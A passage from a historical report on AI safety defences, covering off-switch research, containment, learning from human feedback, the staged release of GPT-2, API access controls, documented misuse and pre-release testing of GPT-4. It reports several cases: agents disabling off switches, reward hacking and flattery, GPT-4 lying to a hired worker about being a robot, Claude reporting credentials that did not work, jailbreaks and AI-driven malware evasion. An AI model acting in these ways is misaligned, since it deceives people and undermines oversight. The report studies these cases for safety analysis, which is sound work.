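| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |
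| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

The main objection to this design is that a robot certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring, and expects to lose whenever the person might err. Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a mistaken goal can be just as certain, and a robot that keeps learning about people's wishes may lose its reason to defer as its uncertainty shrinks. Some reason can remain even when the robot knows exactly what a person wants, if it takes into account that the person may know facts it doesn't.

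A robot made as unsure as possible could not pick out useful actions to propose, so designers cannot avoid the problem that way. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was sharper when it had more actions to choose from. The person is also the robot's only source of information in the model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

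Later work has refined the argument but has not removed this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing an imperfect person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

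### Containers for systems nobody fully trusts

Researchers also worked on containment, in case these designs failed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out the "AI confinement problem" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. He proposed restricting everything that passes between the system and the outside world, including conversation with its guards. Restricting conversation addresses Vinge's example of a prisoner who escapes by giving the captors advice. Because a useful system cannot be completely sealed, Yampolskiy hoped only to delay harm.

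In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues (2016) discussed how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They wrote that a container must stop the system from tampering with its environment without permission and keep people's observations of it trustworthy during tests. Without the second requirement, an agent could alter its own records and appear to pass a test it had failed.

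Babcock and colleagues thought the earlier proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, much as Vinge had predicted strict rules would be. They argued for lighter containers that researchers would use. They wanted developers to build these early enough to fit them into their ordinary work and check them "without the pressure of needing it to be perfect on the first try". *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) continued this work. Russell and colleagues had suggested developing a system and its container together, so that the design of each could take account of the other's weaknesses.

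The advice was sound, and sandboxes became a standard tool, but the escapes of July 2026 show that containment was still incomplete after large-scale deployment.

### Learning from human feedback

The proposal that spread furthest replaced a written reward with people's judgements. OpenAI had suggested in its account of the boat race that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that such feedback could train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The method works as follows:

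1. The agent tries the task, and the software records short clips of its behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) puts their length at one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The software trains a reward model, a neural network that learns to give preferred clips higher scores.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well according to the reward model.
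5. The software chooses new pairs for people to judge, favouring those on which several versions of the reward model disagree most, and the process repeats.

*B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula that connects scores to choices. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₀, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₀)).

If the model scores two clips 3 and 1, it predicts about an 88% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person picks the other clip, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap between the scores. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and taught it some complex new behaviours with about an hour of human time. This made the method a practical response to scalable oversight.

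For a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way before releasing it in November 2022, so learning from human feedback was in place before the product was widely used. Few other proposals in this history did as well. It probably helped that the method also made chatbots more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it.

The method is only a partial defence against reward hacking. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that an agent could still exploit a learned reward that was slightly wrong. Çağatan and Zhao cite flattery by some OpenAI chat models as an example, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. The method also does not make an agent safe to interrupt. *B-Pref* notes that Christiano and colleagues used A2C as one of their learning programs, and A2C was the one that learned to disable its off switch in the gridworld.

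### Reward hacking and shutdown in 2026

Reward hacking remains unsolved. Çağatan and Zhao found the same gap between visible reward and hidden score in trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They tried giving the models more precise credit for each action, prompting them to explore, and adjusting how random their choices were, but none of these solved it.

One 2016 proposal, from Amodei and colleagues, was to build systems from several parts that check one another. This may be hard to apply to teams of agents, because it helps only if the parts fail independently, and agents that work together might copy one another's cheating.

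Progress on shutdown has also been slow. Research on the off-switch game is still largely theoretical, and the 2025 study lists repeated exchanges between person and machine as future work. This suggests that deployed products do not use the game's design. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their guarantee could extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

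Microsoft has instead written down the behaviour it wants in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which *THE Journal* described in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The shutdown rule does not require a model to be uncertain about its goals, but it works only if training makes the model obey even when continuing to run would help with the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. This report therefore gives a rating of "promised" to the code, a defence that comes well after AI was deployed at scale.

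## Warnings about misuse and the first restricted releases, 2018 to 2020

The research agendas of 2015 to 2017 dealt mainly with AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) considered how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its 26 authors worked at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. They included Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed ways to confine AI.

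They divided the threats into three domains. *Digital security* covers attacks on computers and the people who use them. *Physical security* covers attacks with drones, vehicles and robots. In one scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in an office-cleaning robot of the same make that a ministry uses. The robot cleans alongside the others until it recognises the finance minister, and then the bomb explodes. *Political security* covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

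### Cheaper attacks, and more of them

The central argument of the 2018 report is that AI could reduce the human work needed for an attack. Its main example is phishing, which means tricking people with a message that looks trustworthy. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to huge numbers of people and fools very few. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person and works more often, but somebody has to research the target and write the message. Attackers therefore had to choose between reach and effectiveness. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off, because a program that can do the research and writing for one target can repeat it for any number of others.

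An attack pays when

(chance of success) × (gain from a success) > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a tailored message takes $20 of a skilled person's time and works 1 time in 50. Each success then costs $1,000, so sending the messages is profitable only if a successful one brings in more than that. If software writes an equally good message for 2 cents, the threshold falls to $1.

This sum probably exaggerates the change, because it leaves out costs that software may not lower, such as the cost of moving stolen money without getting caught. Defenders can also copy their software cheaply, as they do with spam filters. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this but expected large organisations to get good defences first, while individuals and small firms would depend on whatever the big technology companies built into their products.

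They also expected attacks that no person could carry out unaided, such as imitating a particular voice or steering every drone in a swarm. They thought some people would be more willing to attack if a machine kept them anonymous and far from the victim.

### Defences posed as questions

Brundage and colleagues were much more tentative about defences. They called their work exploratory and presented most of the technical proposals as questions for further research.

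Participants in the report's workshop considered red teaming clearly valuable, and the report called on AI developers to make it a priority. By early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was using red-teaming tools ahead of its releases.

The workshop's participants were less sure about *formal verification*, which chip makers used to prove how hardware would behave. Many doubted that anyone could do the same for a whole modern AI system. They have been right so far, since no such proof covers a large language model's behaviour.

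In computer security, *responsible disclosure* means telling the maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed its own version, and what would count as a repair. A software company can correct a faulty line of code, but nobody knew how to remove an image classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. They also suggested *bounties*, cash rewards for people who report flaws.

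*Secure hardware* would build protection into the chips that run AI. One idea was a chip that would allow a trained model to be copied off it only after the original was deleted, which would keep the number of copies fixed. The authors knew of no secure processor designed for AI and noted that secure chips cost considerably more than ordinary ones. In 2022, Nvidia announced an AI chip that can shield a running model from other software on the same machine. This only partly fulfils the proposal, because it does not limit the number of copies.

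The proposal with the greatest effect was *controlled access*, which Brundage and colleagues called central access licensing. The model stays on the provider's computers, and customers send it inputs and receive outputs. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses it, forbid harmful uses and cut off customers who break the rules. Brundage and colleagues warned that an attacker might reconstruct the model by sending it many questions and studying the answers, and that the arrangement gives a few companies a great deal of power. Some workshop participants considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

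### GPT-2 in four steps

The report also raised the question of whether researchers should assess the risk of a result before publishing it. A year later OpenAI, where several of the report's authors worked, publicly made such an assessment. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, and at first released only a much smaller version.

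In May it adopted a policy of staged release:

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released model | Share of full size | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Program for detecting GPT-2's text |

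Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, watched how quickly others were building similar models, and gave the larger versions to outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Most of the gain came with the second of these, released in August, and OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest.

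A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 by training it further on their own material. The team produced versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If 1% of a million posts came from GPT-2 and the detector were wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine posts. About five in six flagged posts would then be genuine, compared with about one in eleven at 99.9% accuracy.

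By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse", but it conceded that it could not know of every threat. This does not show whether the delay helped. Malicious users may have stayed away because the best model was unavailable, or because getting a good sample took several attempts.

### The argument over openness

Machine-learning researchers normally published their models, and many objected to OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-2. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who studied language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking headlines. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt.

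The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had better evidence for a related complaint. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, and one of the resulting headlines was about bracing for the robot apocalypse. Yet OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment that outsiders could examine. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure gives a manufacturer time to fix a flaw, but no manufacturer could fix the public's willingness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for full release.

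Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, argued that OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 would disadvantage students and academics with few resources but do little to stop malicious groups from building their own version. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced the model. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to its staff and others. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, published a copy.

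Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued more generally that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. In his view, Photoshop did not ruin society because everybody learned that photographs can be faked. He accepted restrictions on destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, since knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it.

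Zhang's argument works best for faked news that a sceptical reader can check. It is weaker for a private message to a lonely person, and it does not apply to spam, which succeeds through volume. He also suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date, a compromise that would have met one of EFF's complaints.

OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce the model and that it was unsure the decision was right. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told critics they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. Jack Clark, its policy director, gave a longer-term reason for the decision. He said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that developers of far more powerful systems would need past examples of handling risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

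This reply justifies a rehearsal, but not the alarm that came with it. Oren Etzioni, who had called for safe softbots in 1994 and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released its text generator, Grover, in stages. Developers were already staging releases before language models came into wide use, although nobody has shown that this prevented any harm.

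### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was over 100 times as large as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that people found it difficult to distinguish several paragraphs of GPT-3's writing from human work, and called this "a concerning milestone". The paper warned that good machine-written text could make phishing, fraud and disinformation easier by removing the need for people who write well.

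This time OpenAI offered an application programming interface (API) instead of a download. The API, which opened in June 2020, let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: the API would earn money, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily than with a downloadable model.

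OpenAI admitted a limited number of customers at first. Before a customer's product could go live, staff reviewed who would use it, how freely those users could generate text and how the customer would deal with abuse. Customers could reduce the risk by filtering outputs, keeping a person involved or restricting the product to certain topics. OpenAI would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or deception.

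OpenAI therefore controlled access to GPT-3 before the model reached many people. Unlike most safety measures, this also suited the company's business, because it could charge for each use of a model that customers could not copy. In September 2020, after receiving tens of thousands of applications for the API, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

The human review became harder to sustain as OpenAI gained customers. When OpenAI ended the waiting list, IT Pro could not establish whether staff would still examine each project (*OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*). Monitoring also had gaps. A program called AkiraBot later used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it spammed, which helped the messages get past filters. According to OODA Loop, it reached 80,000 sites and went unnoticed for four months,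 until the security firm SentinelOne alerted OpenAI.

### Audits, bounties and shared incidents

Customers and the public had to take OpenAI's word for all this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), published two months before the API opened, examined how developers could make claims about safety, security, fairness or privacy that others could verify. Three of its proposals concerned outside scrutiny.

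In a *third-party audit*, an independent examiner sees confidential material and publishes a judgement without revealing that material. In an early example from 2020, Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to check its code for bias against women and ethnic minorities. The software was already in use, and a company that pays its auditor can influence what the auditor examines.

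*Bias and safety bounties* pay people to find bias and safety problems in AI systems, as software companies already do for security flaws. Twitter ran one of the first in the summer of 2021. It published the program that had cropped users' photographs and offered prizes for evidence of harm. The winner showed that the program favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. Bounties for language models came later. OpenAI started a bounty programme in April 2023, five months after releasing ChatGPT, but excluded jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics.

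*Incident sharing* means pooling records of failures so that developers can learn from one another's. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, with support from the Partnership on AI, an industry and research coalition. It collects mainly news reports, so it omits most failures that companies keep to themselves. Laws requiring developers to report serious incidents came later.

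### The forecasts and the record

Near the end of the five years that Brundage and colleagues had considered, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but other misuse was more common than they had expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers to hinder propaganda, but a trial showed that this had little effect on violations. The staff came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the greater risk.

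The forecast about tailored deception has held up better. Brundage and colleagues predicted that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI's report also covers accounts that posed as law firms and US officials, and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister.

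Automated hacking arrived after the five-year horizon, but much as the authors had described. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group posed as security testers and directed Claude, Anthropic's family of models, against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported finding login details that did not work.

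A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found the same way of working among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from governments to lone individuals. One group, apparently tied to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have long slowed attackers by forcing them to rebuild their tools, and automation removes much of that delay.

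In another case, criminals who had broken into a software supplier collected data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These examples closely fit the 2018 argument about cost, since a few people did work that would previously have taken many skilled people.

Some criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The theft exposed a weakness in controlled access. A provider that vets its customers will already have approved the victim's account, so it has to notice the change in how the account is used.

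Developers' reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens but poor evidence of how often, because they cover only the abuse that a company caught on its own service. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases. A broader count covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This count still includes only people who got caught, and it does not measure how much AI added to the damage.

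### Weapons filters and the novice trial

Brundage and colleagues had also warned that AI could give unskilled people the abilities of experts. By 2025 the most serious version of this worry was that a chatbot might help a novice make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI activated comparable safeguards for biology with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had shown that its model would enable a novice to build such a weapon, but each acted because it could not rule this out.

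The filters came two and a half years after ChatGPT, when AI models were already deployed at scale, but they may still have come before the danger itself. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had the internet without them. The groups began with similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale.

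Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against claims that the chatbots of mid-2025 could already turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a smaller effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial did not test trained biologists or the stronger models released since.

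A plausible explanation for the contrast with hacking is that an AI agent can carry out an intrusion itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells. Even so, the abuses in Anthropic's September 2026 report include a request for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station.

### When the weights are public

Account reviews, bans and filters work only when the model runs on the developer's computers. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so the developer has no account to close. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, much as the Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda.

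A developer can lose control over access without meaning to. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. More often, another organisation builds and publishes a similar model. BLOOM, an open-weight language model about the size of GPT-3, appeared in July 2022, two years after OpenAI opened its API. Its licence prohibited harmful uses but could not stop people who were willing to break it.

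Attackers with ordinary access to a model can also copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, as Brundage and colleagues had feared. Anthropic now counts this practice, known as distillation, among the seven kinds of misuse it tracks.

Controlled access therefore mostly delays misuse until comparable weights are public. The delay can help if defenders use it to repair software or improve detection, but some defensive research needs the weights too. Cohen defended publishing his copy of GPT-2 by arguing that large language models were the best tools for recognising the text they produce.

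## What was warned and what was built before ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Before then, most people who used GPT-3 did so through another company's product, which OpenAI's staff had usually reviewed. ChatGPT was free and open to the public from the first day, so its release is the first good test of whether a developer built the recommended defences before deploying a model at scale.

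### What researchers had warned about by 2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that language models were growing faster than anyone's understanding of what went into them. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it strings words together based on how often they co-occur in its training text, without understanding them. They warned that people would still read meaning into fluent output and trust it. The training text, mostly scraped from the web, was too large for anyone to check, and it over-represented some groups' views and contained abuse of others.

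They mainly recommended that developers collect no more text than they could document. They also asked whether models could watermark their output with a hidden pattern that identifies it as machine-written. An inspector could check for either measure.

The paper also led to a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru, a co-author, co-led a team on AI ethics. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru set conditions for staying, which Google said it accepted as a resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and also a co-author, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. The dispute probably made researchers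 at other companies more careful about criticising their employers' products.

DeepMind, which Google also owned, published a broader list that December. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues described 21 risks in six groups, from discrimination and leaks of private information to deliberate misuse. One group covered the risks of talking to a human-like chatbot. Users might think it more capable than it was, rely on it too much and confide in it. Another group covered false information, including bad medical advice. Weidinger and colleagues also discussed remedies and pointed out that some cause harm of their own. For example, a filter that removes abusive text from the training data may also remove text written by the people it is meant to protect.

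*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (September 2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, was written for engineers. It set out research problems in making models withstand unusual inputs and attacks, monitoring them for hidden or unexpected behaviour, and giving them the right goals. It also proposed using machine learning to defend other computer systems. The authors argued that safety is easier to design in early, citing the internet, whose designers paid little attention to security and which engineers have been patching ever since. Schulman worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI (2022) listed him first among the people it acknowledged for ChatGPT, so the company's engineers must have known about these problems.

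### ChatGPT on its first day

OpenAI's launch post describes three protections. The first was learning from human feedback, which OpenAI credited with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output.

The second was a filter, a separate program that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe text. OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. OpenAI also admitted that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

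The third was a way for users to report bad answers, with a contest that offered a chance to win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. OpenAI cited the 2020 proposals for bias and safety bounties as part of its inspiration, so a small version of that defence existed on release day, five months before the full bounty programme.

Other recommended defences were missing or undocumented. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and the latest step in a gradual process, but opened it to the public all at once, whereas it had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. The launch post mentions no red teaming by outsiders, though there may have been some.

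ChatGPT's text had no watermark either. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector instead. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if a teacher ran it on 100 essays, 20 of them written by ChatGPT, it would catch about 5 of those and wrongly flag about 7 of the 80 written by students. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

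OpenAI released a flawed system partly because some of the flaws were hard to fix in a laboratory. It explained that training had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and that a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. The company hoped users would report problems its staff had not thought of. This is a fair argument for giving some people access, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed to give access to everyone.

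### Bing's waiting list

Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the chatbot's defences in much more detail than OpenAI had given for ChatGPT. Microsoft last updated that document in April, so some of the measures may have come after the launch. Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023), issued in February, told people to submit their accounts for approval, so the waiting list was already in place at launch.

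Microsoft and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, testing it without added safeguards and trying to make it produce harmful answers. A second team then attacked Bing over several rounds before anyone outside could use it. Users had to sign in, which made it easier to act against abuse, and Microsoft refused accounts belonging to children who needed a parent's consent. Filters checked both what users typed and what the chatbot wrote.

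Microsoft also built an automatic test for harmful conversations:

1. Experts wrote outlines of conversations that might go wrong.
2. A program followed each outline and talked to Bing as if it were a user.
3. GPT-4 read the conversations and labelled the harmful ones, using guidelines adapted from those that human experts follow.
4. Staff revised the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's.
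5. The labels produced a score, which Microsoft recalculated whenever the product changed.

Using GPT-4 to label conversations let Microsoft check far more of them than people could read. But the product being checked also ran on GPT-4, so both could miss the same problems. Comparing GPT-4's labels with people's reduces that risk only for the kinds of conversation that people also checked.

Despite the tests, in mid-February Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had learned during the preview that very long chats could lead to replies that were repetitive or not in the intended tone. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, it limited each chat to five exchanges. Microsoft found the fault and limited it while many people were still on the waiting list, which is how staged release is supposed to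 work.

### GPT-4's six months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it under that name on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes six months of safety work in between. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to healthcare, tried to find dangerous behaviour in the model. OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which affected what they looked for.

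Testers found that an early version of GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine on questions about weapons of mass destruction, although its longer answers tended to contain mistakes. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and had it find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The supplier insisted on a university address, but the chemical arrived at the tester's home.

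OpenAI used such findings to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Human ratings alone had made an early version too cautious in some ways, so OpenAI added a second source of reward. GPT-4 answered a prompt, and another copy of GPT-4 sorted the answer into a category from a written list, such as a plain refusal or an answer with harmful content. The model earned a reward for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. Without the reward for answering, it could have scored well by refusing everything.

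In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to answer requests that OpenAI disallowed. On a standard set of prompts used to provoke abusive text, GPT-4 gave abusive answers 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Both results come from OpenAI and cover attacks it already knew about. OpenAI said that jailbreaks were still possible and that it had tested its safeguards mainly in English. In a later revision of the system card, it credited an engineer, Shane Jones, with finding that GPT-4 would sometimes make images from requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

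The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran an early test related to loss of control. ARC put GPT-4 in a program that let the model run code and hand work to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at making money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding being shut down. In one task, GPT-4 asked a hired worker for help with a test designed to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

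ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 and could not train them further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version was better at some relevant skills, and that ARC would need to test it before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. When OpenAI published these results, Bing's users had already been talking to a version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

The table grades what each company documented. "None described" means that the company's account mentions no such measure.

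| Defence | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bing, February 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | In place | None described | In place |
| Filters for harmful text | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Red teaming before release | None described | In place | In place, with outside experts |
| Gradual access | Absent | In place | Partial: subscribers at once, developers from a waiting list |
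| Action against abusive accounts | None described | In place | In place |
| Exclusion of young children | None described | In place | None described |
| Test of ability to copy itself and gather resources | None described | None described | Partial: early versions only |

Most of the improvement came within four months of ChatGPT's release, but much of the work behind it had started earlier. OpenAI was recruiting experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. It did not mention such a test when it released ChatGPT. It may have thought a weaker model needed less scrutiny. That would be reasonable for the risk of helping someone make weapons, but less so for the harm from bad advice, which depends as much on how many people ask as on how capable the model is.

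### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. They also wanted governments to track large collections of AI chips and require watermarks on AI-generated content.

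Engineers could act on several of these requests, but it is hard to tell whether a model will be "more powerful than GPT-4" before it is trained. A limit on computing power would have been easier to check.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the call for a pause. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. There was still no standard outside audit in early 2026.

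Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records what would make competitors less likely to race. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would help, and that a quieter launch would too. OpenAI called this kind of forecasting experimental and released the model without the extra delay.

### Hinton, and two shorter statements

Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with his students in 2012, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He worried about fake content, malicious users and machines that might become more intelligent than people. He said that Google had acted responsibly, and he proposed no design for making AI safer. He later suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research, and an auditor could check whether they did. His departure probably did more to make concern about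 AI's dangers respectable than to change any product.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, ran the center. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no requests for engineers, which is largely why so many people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, but several other events had also pushed governments to act on AI safety, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed.

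The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories including Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Developers would have to show that a system was controllable before they built it, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The statement did not specify a test of controllability. The United States had not come close to such a ban by November 2026, when a general AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

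### Did the letters distract from present harms?

The pause letter's first citation was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but Gebru, Bender and two co-authors rejected the letter within days. They wrote that it exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention to imagined futures while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and to tell people when content was machine-made.

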